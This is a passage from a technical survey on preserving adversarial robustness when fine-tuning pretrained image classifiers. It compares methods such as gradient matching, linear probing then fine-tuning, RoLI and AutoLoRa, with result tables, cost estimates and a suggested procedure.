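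Another concern is that Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked their models with the ART library's version of Auto-PGD, using the cross-entropy loss, and that version did poorly in Cinà and colleagues' comparison. The ten random restarts may make up for some of the weakness, but the full AutoAttack would be more convincing. On a new dataset, the method is mainly useful for copying robustness into a different architecture once a robust model for that dataset exists.

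### Matching input gradients

The input gradient J(x) measures how the loss changes with each pixel, so a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about J(x)·δ. Matching a robust model's input gradients therefore constrains the network's behaviour near each clean image, whereas LwF constrains it only at the image itself.

In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) used this idea to transfer robustness between tasks. They put a new head on a frozen robust backbone and trained it on clean images of the new task. This model was the teacher for a second network, the student, which they trained on clean images for 200 epochs. The student's loss had two extra terms. One was the squared distance between the student's input gradients and the teacher's. The other came from a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell the two kinds of gradient apart, and was lower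 when the discriminator failed to do so.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a teacher trained on Tiny ImageNet. The two students differ in how Chan and colleagues enlarged the images for the teacher.

| Model | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing on the robust backbone | 77.2% | 28.0% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| Gradient matching, ordinary resizing | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
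| Gradient matching, learned enlargement | 93.2% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

With ordinary resizing, gradient matching beat linear probing by 11.5 points in clean accuracy and 20.5 points under PGD-100. It came close to adversarial training, and an epoch took 347 seconds instead of 815. The student with learned enlargement looked almost as robust under PGD-10 but lost more than half of that accuracy under PGD-100, so its gradients were a poor guide to its behavior further from the image.

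The most surprising result may have a similar problem. A teacher built on a backbone for handwritten digits reached only 33.4% clean and 0.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet its student reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Robust accuracy had fallen by 13.4 points between PGD-10 and PGD-20, and Chan and colleagues report no attack with more steps on that student. Without AutoAttack results, none of these figures can be safely compared with those of newer methods.

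*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) points to a likely cause. A gradient predicts the effect of a perturbation only while the loss is nearly linear around the image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the part of the effect that the gradient failed to predict kept growing during clean training but stayed small during adversarial training. The paper finds direct gradient matching ineffective and proposes an indirect form, which relies on adversarial training to keep the loss nearly linear.

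More recent work on learning from robust teachers also uses adversarial examples. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives more weight to training images whose adversarial examples transfer between models, and reports higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than earlier distillation methods. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains a robust auto-encoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the image, and places it in front of the unchanged pretrained backbone. Its theory links stable features to downstream robustness, which supports penalizing feature changes under attack as well as on clean images.

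## Training the classifier head before the backbone

Another option is to train the head on a frozen backbone first, then train the whole network. This changes only the order of training, whereas penalties and constraints change the training loss or the layers. When trained on clean images, this schedule has raised a robust backbone's downstream robust accuracy in some transfers and lowered it in others. It has worked better with adversarial examples in both stages, but most of that gain comes from one dataset, Stanford Dogs, where training the head alone works just as well.

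### How a random head distorts the features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this schedule, called linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT). They analyse a two-layer linear network with output v·Bx. The matrix B is the backbone, which turns an input x into k features, and the vector v is the head. With a squared-error loss L and a target y, the gradient for one training example is

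$$\nabla_B L = 2\,(v\cdot Bx-y)\;v\,x^{\top}$$

If v is random, the error in brackets is usually large, and the update pushes the features along v, a direction unrelated to the task. The factor xᵀ limits the update to input directions in the training data, so Bu never changes for a direction u perpendicular to every training input. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of some inputs but not others, although the same head classifies them all. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

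Suppose the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the backbone computes x₁ + x₂, so the right head is v = 2. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 2. Fine-tuning can change the backbone's first weight, b₁, but not its second. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant because v and b₁ each change in proportion to the other's value. These two constraints determine where training ends.

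| Starting head | Final head | Final backbone weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from linear probing | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| −2 | −2 | (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 |

All three models fit the training input, but only the one that started from the probed head predicts (0, 1) correctly. Large early gradients are only part of the problem, because the model that started from a zero head also gets (0, 1) wrong, even though the first gradient reaching its backbone is exactly zero. The distortion occurs because the backbone changes while the head's weights are still far from a solution.

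Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the pretrained features are perfect, the error on shifted data, L_shift, satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\;\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\;\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2},\qquad \varphi^2=\left|(v_0\cdot v_*)^2-(v_*\cdot v_*)^2\right|$$

Here v₀ is the starting head, v_* is the correct head, and w_* holds the correct weights of the whole network. σ_min measures how much the shifted data vary in their least variable direction, and cos θ measures how much the features rely on directions missing from the training data. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the error. If the head starts at v_*, φ is zero and the bound no longer implies any error.

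Kumar and colleagues prove only that LP-FT leaves perfect features undistorted. This result is weak because a linear-probed head on perfect features already fits the training data, so the gradient is zero when fine-tuning starts. They call the result a first cut and give no upper bound on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect.

The paper's experiments are stronger evidence. They covered ten tests of distribution shift, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on the original kind of image and 59.3% on the shifted kind. Linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT averaged 85.7% and 68.9%. On one dataset of animal photographs, LP-FT moved the features about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did. The advantage of preserving features depended on their quality. With a weaker backbone, full fine-tuning beat linear probing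 on the shifted images too, 71% to 66%.

### Whether the argument covers adversarial attacks

None of those experiments used an adversarial attack. Kumar and colleagues note that their shift error can be written as a worst case over all inputs of limited size, which resembles an attack. However, this worst case covers a whole region around zero, while an attacker can only change a real image slightly. An attack's success therefore depends on how quickly the output changes as the image changes.

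In the example above, changing each input value by up to r can move the output by 4r with the probed head, 3.25r after starting from the zero head, and 4r after starting from a head of −2. The two distorted models are wrong about (0, 1), but neither is easier to attack near the training input than the model with the probed head. Feature distortion and the loss of adversarial robustness are therefore separate problems, and preventing one may not prevent the other.

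A good head could still help a deep network by keeping its weights closer to the original robust weights. But whatever the head, training on the clean loss does not encourage stability under perturbation, so later fine-tuning steps can reduce robustness.

Nern and colleagues ran the most direct test, using clean images throughout. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet backbone.

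| Transfer | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
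| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

Across six transfers, LP-FT raised robust accuracy over full fine-tuning by 6 to 20 points in three, lowered it by 2.5 and 4 points in two, and made no difference in one. Clean accuracy barely changed. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, LP-FT always ended far below linear probing in robust accuracy, so clean training still removed much of the robustness despite the better starting head.

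Shafahi and colleagues also trained the head first in their run with a near-zero penalty, but the model still lost almost all of its robustness. Training the head first is therefore not enough to preserve robustness. They did not repeat the run with a random head, so it is unclear from this experiment whether training the head first helped.

The size of the head's weights may partly explain why linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) can give lower robust accuracy than full fine-tuning. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that these weights grow more during linear probing than during fine-tuning, and that LP-FT generally changes the features less when they are large. With larger weights, a small change in the features has a larger effect on the class scores. Training can then fit the data without changing the features much, but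 an attacker can also change the prediction by moving the features less. In Nern and colleagues' transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, attacks could move the features a shorter average distance after LP-FT than after full fine-tuning (6.44 against 8.93), yet robust accuracy was lower after LP-FT.

*BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) tests the same schedule, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT), on models trained to withstand image corruptions such as blur and noise. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning alone by 1.7 to 2.9 points in all three transfers from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet, but did worse in all six transfers from CIFAR-10. Linear probing did very badly in those six, which fits Kumar and colleagues' condition that the pretrained features must suit the new task. These results are only indirect evidence about adversarial attacks, because corruptions are not chosen to fool the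 model.

### Robust Linear Initialization

Hua and colleagues use adversarial examples in both stages and call the method Robust Linear Initialization, or RoLI:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train the head on PGD-7 examples at 8/255.
2. Keep that head and continue with adversarial fine-tuning, either of the whole network or of small modules or biases.

Any added modules must start with no effect, so that the second stage begins from exactly the model the first produced. For LoRA, initializing only B to zero achieves this. The paper's appendix lists zero as the initial value for both matrices, but then neither could train, and the CIFAR-10 results show that they did.

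The table compares RoLI with its two components on a robust Swin-B. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, random head | Adversarial linear probing alone | RoLI with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
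| CUB-200 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 |

RoLI improves full fine-tuning on every dataset, by an average of 7.7 points clean and 6.2 points robust. Hua and colleagues also tried it with adapters, LoRA and bias tuning. Over all four methods, the average gains are 3.88 points clean and 2.44 robust. (The caption of their results table swaps these two figures.)

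### Where the gain comes from

Stanford Dogs accounts for two thirds of the gain in both clean and robust accuracy under full fine-tuning. Without it, the average gains are 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 in robust accuracy, and most of the remaining robust gain comes from Caltech-256. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, robust accuracy rises by less than two points.

On Dogs, the second stage contributed almost nothing. It left clean accuracy unchanged and raised robust accuracy by 0.12 points, or about ten of the 8,580 test images. AutoAttack gave identical results before and after the second stage at both 4/255 and 8/255. RoLI does well on Dogs because it keeps the adversarially trained head and barely changes the backbone, which full fine-tuning from a random head would have damaged.

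The Dogs dataset is also an unusually easy test of transfer, because its photographs come from ImageNet, whose classes already include dog breeds. Hua and colleagues do not report how many of the test photographs were in the backbone's training set, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen on datasets new to the backbone.

On CUB-200, a robust head even lowered PGD-10 accuracy for small modules, by 1.5 points with adapters, 2.9 with LoRA and 4.2 with bias tuning. All three models finished close to the 24.56% that adversarial linear probing reached, possibly because the second stage changed them little from a poor starting point. On Dogs, small modules gained more from the second stage than full fine-tuning did. With LoRA, RoLI reached 38.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 30.9% for linear probing and 32.4% for LoRA from a random head.

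The learning rate probably explains part of the benefit. A random head needs large steps to learn the classes, and those steps also move the backbone. Full fine-tuning from a random head worked best at a base learning rate of 0.0005 on all five datasets, while with RoLI it worked best at 0.0001 or less. The comparison is slightly unfair because Hua and colleagues searched lower rates for RoLI than for the random head. This is unlikely to matter much, since they also tried 0.0001 with the random head and it was never the best rate.

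Two other comparisons would be more informative. The first would start from a random head and train it with a higher learning rate than the backbone. LP-FT beat this option in one of Kumar and colleagues' distribution-shift tests. The second would also start from a random head but train for as many epochs as RoLI's two stages combined. Kumar and colleagues matched total training in their ImageNet experiment, and LP-FT still did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

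Hua and colleagues also describe RoLI as a new state of the art, ahead of TWINS and AutoLoRa. But the figures for both TWINS and AutoLoRa come from a ResNet-50, so the comparison mixes the effect of the network with that of the method.

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, repeated RoLI on Dogs with a robust Swin-B and found less benefit in the second stage. They trained and tested at the same budget.

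| Method on Stanford Dogs | 4/255, clean / PGD-10 | 8/255, clean / PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, random head | 69.11 / 39.28 | 65.28 / 24.48 |
| Adversarial linear probing alone | 91.47 / 68.96 | 88.02 / 34.15 |
| RoLI with full fine-tuning | 89.39 / 64.64 | 86.15 / 36.56 |
| Bias tuning, random head | 89.34 / 66.93 | 86.19 / 37.18 |

At 4/255, the second stage lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points and clean accuracy by 2.1. At 8/255, it raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, but bias tuning from a random head did slightly better with only one adversarial run. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because each is the peak across training epochs, measured on the test images. They also differ from Hua and colleagues' figures by up to 11 points for the same method and budget, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

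### Cheaper ways to train the head

The first stage of RoLI needs an attack at every step even though it updates only the head. Hua and colleagues tested two substitutes that need no attacks: a linear probe trained on clean images and a logistic regression fitted to the backbone's features. On Dogs, both improved on a randomly initialized head with little extra computation, though RoLI was more robust.

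On Caltech-256, a clean probe followed by adversarial full fine-tuning gave 83.23% clean and 52.85% robust accuracy, which is 5.9 and 3.7 points better than starting from a random head. The clean probe therefore gave nearly all of RoLI's gain in clean accuracy and about 60% of its gain in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gave 93.34% clean and 59.34% robust accuracy, practically the same as a random head.

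Before RoLI, *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) trained a head on clean images and then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially, citing Kumar and colleagues. It used this procedure as a finishing step for self-supervised backbones. Its labels came from automatically grouping the images rather than from a new task.

How much robustness is lost by training a linear probe on clean rather than adversarial examples depends on the backbone. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) compared the two kinds of probing on several self-supervised backbones. The difference was much smaller for its own, more robust backbone than for the others. If the features are already stable, training the head on adversarial examples helps less.

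Using a weaker attack also saves time. Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD-7 with a single gradient step in the first stage and kept PGD-7 in the second. Robust accuracy on Dogs was 65.73% at 4/255 and 37.35% at 8/255, about one percentage point higher than with PGD-7 in both stages.

### When to stop after the head

The clean gap can also help in deciding whether to run the second stage, because its correlation with the robust gap was 0.896 across Hua and colleagues' 51 models. ViT-B showed the same pattern. On Caltech-256, its clean gap was +4%, and adversarial linear probing was 31% more robust than full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its clean gap was −8%, and adversarial linear probing was 31% less robust.

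That comparison uses full fine-tuning from a random head, and RoLI improves on that method. When linear probing is compared with RoLI instead, a small clean gap means only that the second stage will add little, not that linear probing will do better. On Swin-B, the second stage added 23.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the clean gap was −8%, and one point on Caltech-256, where it was −3%.

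A backbone's robustness on its source data is a less precise guide. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that ResNets more vulnerable on ImageNet were usually also more vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. Source robustness can therefore help in choosing between backbones, but it cannot identify an unsuitable dataset. For example, the backbone that dropped to 0% on Fashion-MNIST was robust on ImageNet.

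These results suggest the following procedure, with all choices made on validation images:

1. Train a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned model on clean images and compute the clean gap. If the probe is already accurate and robust enough, stop.
2. If adversarial examples are too expensive, continue from the probe with clean fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Measure robust accuracy often, and go back to the last good checkpoint once it falls below the required level.
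3. If they are affordable and the clean gap is about 3% or less, train the head on adversarial examples and treat the result as a possible final model. If the gap is about 8% or more, keep the clean head and go straight to adversarial fine-tuning. Between these values, the evidence gives no clear answer, so try the adversarial head first.
4. Begin adversarial fine-tuning at a fifth to a tenth of the learning rate that suits a random head, and save the starting model for comparison.
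5. After about a quarter of the planned epochs, compare the two models on the same images, using PGD with both the cross-entropy and the CW loss. Continue only if robust accuracy has risen by more than two standard errors, or if clean accuracy has risen by that much without a loss of robustness. Otherwise, keep the starting model.

The 3% and 8% thresholds come from only two datasets, and using a quarter of the epochs is an untested judgement. The rule also needs enough validation images. Hua and colleagues held out 771 for Caltech-256. If two models' results differ on 77 of these images, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the rule would probably miss the one-point gain in robust accuracy from the second stage on that dataset.

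## When to add adversarial examples back, and what each method costs to train

Adversarial fine-tuning with PGD-7 takes about eight times as much computation as clean fine-tuning, and with PGD-10 about eleven times as much. Training fewer parameters barely reduces this. Adversarial fine-tuning helps most when the downstream dataset is large and the backbone's features fit it poorly. With very few images per class, a head trained on clean images can be better on every measure. Newer methods such as AutoLoRa and perturbation schedules mainly reduce the number of wasted runs, because each attack still takes as long as before.

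### Counting passes through the network

Clean fine-tuning needs one forward and backward pass per image in each epoch. PGD-k needs k passes to build the adversarial example and one more to update the weights. Liu and colleagues used PGD-10 to fine-tune for 60 epochs on Stanford Dogs, which has 12,000 training images, so their training took 7.92 million passes. The same schedule would take 5.76 million passes with PGD-7 and 720,000 with clean images.

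A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a forward pass alone counts as a third of a full pass. The table applies this rule to training on 12,000 images for 60 epochs per stage.

| Method | Passes per image and epoch | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean linear probing, cached features | One forward run per image in total | 4,000 |
| Clean linear probing, new augmentation each epoch | 1/3 | 240,000 |
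| Clean retraining of the last quarter of the network | 1/2 | 360,000 |
| Clean full fine-tuning | 1 | 720,000 |
| LwF, cached features of the original backbone | 1, plus one forward run per image | 724,000 |
| LwF, original backbone run live | 4/3 | 960,000 |
| Adversarial linear probing, PGD-7 | 7 1/3 | 5.28 million |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning, PGD-7 | 8 | 5.76 million |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning, PGD-10 | 11 | 7.92 million |
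| TRADES or AutoLoRa, PGD-10 | 12 | 8.64 million |
| RoLI, both stages with PGD-7 | 7 1/3, then 8 | 11.04 million |

Clean linear probing takes little computation because a frozen backbone gives the same features for the same image in every epoch. With a ResNet-50, the stored features of all 12,000 images take about 100 MB. Random crops and flips change the features, so they require either running the backbone forward in every epoch or caching several versions of each image. Computing ten versions would take the equivalent of 40,000 passes.

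The LwF penalty can share this cache. In Shafahi and colleagues' recipe, the head trains alone for the first half of the steps, without augmentation, so the stored features can be the head's input in the first half and the penalty's target in the second. This reduces the total to about 364,000 passes.

Adversarial linear probing cannot use cached backbone features, because each attack targets the current head, which changes with every update. Each attack step also needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which requires a backward pass through the whole backbone. Freezing the backbone therefore saves only the final backward pass through it, about 8% of the total compute.

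Every adversarial method can save more compute by skipping the weight gradients during attack steps, which need only the gradient for the image. This cuts each step to about two thirds of a pass, so PGD-7 training takes about 5.7 passes per image instead of 8. In PyTorch, calling `torch.autograd.grad` for the image alone skips the weight gradients.

The number of epochs and attack steps can affect the number of training passes more than the choice of method does. Hua and colleagues trained on 10,800 of the Dogs images for 40 epochs with PGD-7. With these settings, the two stages of RoLI together take at most 6.9 million passes, fewer than the single PGD-10 stage in the TWINS experiments.

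A hyperparameter search multiplies all these figures by the number of runs. For full fine-tuning from a random head, Hua and colleagues searched four learning rates and four values of weight decay. A full grid would take 16 runs, or 92 million passes in the 60-epoch example with PGD-7. Evaluation can also take a lot of compute, because AutoAttack can use 1,900 gradient steps on an image that survives every attack. If 500 of 1,000 test images survive, those images alone need almost a million steps, which is more than a clean fine-tuning run takes and far more than training a head on cached features.

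### Why small modules save memory but little time

LoRA, adapters and bias tuning freeze most weights, but each attack step still runs forward and backward through every layer. The update doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights, which saves at most a third of one of the eight passes. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on training time for a ViT-B adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 4090 graphics card. They extrapolated the 40-epoch times from the time per step.

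| Method | Peak memory | Time per step | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 s | 4.86 h |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 s | 7.08 h |
| SAFT | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 s | 4.84 h |

LoRA used 6% less memory than full fine-tuning but took 46% longer per step, probably because its added matrices require extra operations in every layer, which each attack step repeats. Adding their product BA to the frozen matrix before the attack, then separating the two again for the update, can avoid most of this extra time. The attack stays the same, and the time per step should be close to that of full fine-tuning.

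The memory savings are small because most of the memory in this test goes to activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. PEFT mainly saves the memory that would store gradients and the optimizer's running averages for the frozen weights, and these savings grow with the size of the backbone. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with the Adam optimizer, SAFT saves at least 2.2 GiB on ViT-L and 4.5 GiB on ViT-H, two larger versions of the same network.

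Adversarial LoRA takes about as long to train as full fine-tuning, but it needs much less storage. Hua and colleagues' LoRA settings for ViT-B add 0.59 million parameters, or about 2.4 MB per task plus the head, compared with about 344 MB for a full copy of the network. This makes adversarial LoRA attractive for someone who has to keep models for dozens of tasks.

### How many images adversarial fine-tuning needs

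Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of training images per class in CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 and compared three ways of getting a robust model:

- adversarial training from scratch on the downstream images
- fine-tuning a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 on PGD-3 examples at 5/255
- training a linear head on the same frozen backbone with clean images

The comparison covered clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD-20 and the average of the two. With very few images per class in CIFAR-100, the clean-trained head was best on all three. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy, but the clean-trained head always had better clean accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, and the clean-trained head was best overall on small subsets while adversarial fine-tuning was best overall on large ones. Training from scratch was worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both clean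 and robust accuracy.

A plausible reason is that the frozen backbone keeps the robustness it learned from more than a million ImageNet images, while adversarial fine-tuning has to learn robustness from a few downstream images. Adversarial training overfits small datasets badly, as expected from Schmidt and colleagues' work on sample sizes.

Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial fine-tuning takes about three times as much compute as training the clean head, because the attack has three steps. The ratio is probably closer to ten, even without cached features, because a clean head needs no backward pass through the backbone. How much of the network the adversarial runs updated is also unclear. The appendix describes freezing the feature extractor and training only the last layer on adversarial examples. If the data-size experiment used that setup, it compared two kinds of linear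 probing, and full adversarial fine-tuning might need more images to outperform the clean head.

Hua and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how the best method depends on the amount of training data. On their Caltech-256 split, which has 57 training images per class, training the robust Swin-B's head on adversarial rather than clean examples raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 66.1% to 68.1%. Adversarial full fine-tuning from a random head did worse than both, at 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, which has thousands of images per class, full fine-tuning did best, averaging 76.1%, compared with 60.7% for the adversarially trained head and 56.1% for the clean-trained head.

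The number of images explains only part of this, because the two datasets also differ in how well the backbone's features suit them. The average is a crude measure, since it weights clean and robust accuracy equally. Someone with a small dataset can repeat the comparison on it with little compute, because few images mean few passes through the network.

### Whether the robust backbone still matters

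Liu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary backbone is good enough when fine-tuning uses adversarial examples. They applied the same adversarial fine-tuning to a ResNet-50 from three sets of starting weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
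| Ordinary ImageNet | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust ImageNet | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

With the same number of downstream passes, the robust backbone scored 11 to 18 points higher on clean accuracy and 6 to 9 points higher on robust accuracy than the ordinary one.

### AutoLoRa and the conflict between two gradients

TRADES trains one backbone on both a clean and an adversarial objective. Xu and colleagues computed the gradient of each objective with respect to the backbone's weights and found that the two gradients pointed in very different directions. They argue that this makes training unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters.

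Whether the difference does harm depends on the angle. Let g_c be the clean gradient and g_a the adversarial one. A small step of size η against their sum lowers the clean loss by about

$$\eta\left(\|g_c\|^2+g_c\cdot g_a\right)$$

Low similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients is a problem only when it falls below zero, because the adversarial objective then cancels part of the progress on clean images. At zero, the gradients are perpendicular and neither objective slows the other. Xu and colleagues describe the directions as perpendicular and sometimes conflicting. They also note that TWINS had higher similarity and higher robust accuracy than plain TRADES. However, TWINS also changes the normalization, so this is weak evidence that the conflict itself lowers robustness.

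AutoLoRa, their method, keeps the clean gradient away from the backbone. It adds a temporary low-rank branch BA to the backbone's weights θ and sends the clean images through the sum, while adversarial examples x̃ go through the backbone alone. With h for the class scores, the loss for one image is

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h_{\theta}(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_{\theta}(\tilde x),\,h_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

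The bar over θ means that no gradient reaches the backbone through that term, so the first term trains only the branch and the head, which both routes share. The second term trains the backbone on adversarial examples. The third term, a KL divergence, measures how far the backbone's predictions on the perturbed image are from the branch's predictions on the clean one, so the backbone still learns about clean images indirectly. The branch is no longer needed after training, so the final model is the same size as the original. Ordinary LoRA instead freezes the backbone and keeps the added matrices.

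Automatic schedules replace most of the hyperparameter search. If a is the branch's accuracy on clean training images, the weights in each epoch are

$$\lambda_1=1-a,\qquad \lambda_2=6a$$

Early in training, when a = 0.2, most of the weight is on learning the clean images (λ₁ = 0.8, λ₂ = 1.2). Once a reaches 0.9, the clean term has almost no weight and the backbone closely follows the branch's predictions (λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 5.4).

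The learning rate starts at 0.01 and follows a rule borrowed from Auto-PGD. At set epochs, if robust validation accuracy has not improved often enough, or if neither the best accuracy nor the learning rate has changed since the last check, training halves the rate and returns to the best weights so far. The paper probably misprints the inequality in the first condition. As printed, it counts the epochs in which robust accuracy fell and halves the rate if there were few, which would slow training when it is going well. Auto-PGD counts improvements instead.

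The results below are for a robust ResNet-50, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | TRADES | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.33 / 51.67 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.25 / 28.26 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
| DTD (textures) | 52.99 / 23.35 | 53.35 / 25.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 62.68 / 12.73 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
| CUB-200 | 57.27 / 23.09 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
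| Caltech-256 | 66.78 / 42.17 | 69.85 / 42.63 |

AutoLoRa raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.7 points and clean accuracy by 2.0. With a ResNet-18, the average gains were 1.8 and 2.3 points. The largest gain in robust accuracy, 4.7 points on Stanford Dogs, was less than half a point under the PGD-10 attack.

The schedules may be more useful than these gains. When Xu and colleagues used the automatic learning rate with TWINS on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under PGD-10 stayed within 0.4 points of the tuned version on three datasets and was 1.3 points lower on the fourth. One AutoLoRa run takes 8.64 million passes in the 60-epoch example, about a tenth as many as a 16-run search with PGD-7. Xu and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but it still has preset values, such as the exponent α on the accuracy a, which is normally 1. On CIFAR-100, any α from 0.2 to 3 gave 31–34% robust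 accuracy under PGD-10, while α = 5 gave 20%.

AutoLoRa cannot make up for an ordinary backbone on a small dataset. With a ResNet-18, replacing the ordinary backbone with a robust one trained at 4/255 raised PGD-10 accuracy from 27.2% to 32.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. On DTD, which has 2,760 training images, the same change raised accuracy from 9.6% to 27.3%. Even a backbone trained at 1/255 reached 24.4% on DTD.

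### Raising the perturbation budget during training

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* proposed Epsilon-Scheduling for non-robust backbones. The schedule starts with clean images and increases the perturbation budget linearly to its target. On the aircraft dataset, with a target of 4/255, six non-robust backbones ended at 3–8% clean accuracy without the schedule and at 53–82% with it.

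Where ordinary adversarial fine-tuning already worked, the schedule mostly lowered robustness and raised clean accuracy. Across 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell in nine, by up to 5.3 points, while clean accuracy in those nine rose by 5 to 14 points. The paper still reports a consistent improvement because it also measures expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which rose in all 30. But higher clean accuracy raises this average, so accuracy at a particular budget is a better guide for someone who needs robustness there.

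The six backbones in this comparison are all ordinary ones, and the case for the schedule is weaker with a robust backbone. Adversarial fine-tuning from a robust backbone usually learns the classes without the schedule, and an opening phase of clean epochs could erase the inherited robustness before adversarial training begins.

A safer version for a robust backbone would first train only the head, on clean images, then start adversarial fine-tuning at the perturbation budget used to train the backbone and raise it, for example from 4/255 to 8/255. This is a guess based on the results above and needs to be compared with a fixed budget.

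A budget schedule saves computation only if it reduces the number of attack steps, because a PGD step takes equally long at every budget. Epochs at zero budget need no attack, so if a quarter of the 60 epochs were clean, PGD-7 training would take 4.5 million passes instead of 5.76 million. Using fewer attack steps while the budget is small would save more.

### Signs that clean images are no longer enough

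Adversarial examples are most clearly needed when clean fine-tuning has been tried with several numbers of retrained blocks and several penalty strengths, and no setting reaches both the clean and the robust accuracy that the application needs. More clean training is then unlikely to help. This shortfall is more likely when the target perturbation budget is larger than the one used to train the backbone.

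Adversarial linear probing then shows whether the head or the features limit robustness. On CIFAR-10 with Swin-B, robust accuracy was 21.9% with a clean-trained head, 37.3% with an adversarially trained head and 59.1% after adversarially fine-tuning the network. Training the head adversarially accounts for 15 points of the difference, and the other 22 require changing the features. On Caltech-256, the adversarially trained head beat full fine-tuning from a randomly initialized head, so the features were already good enough.

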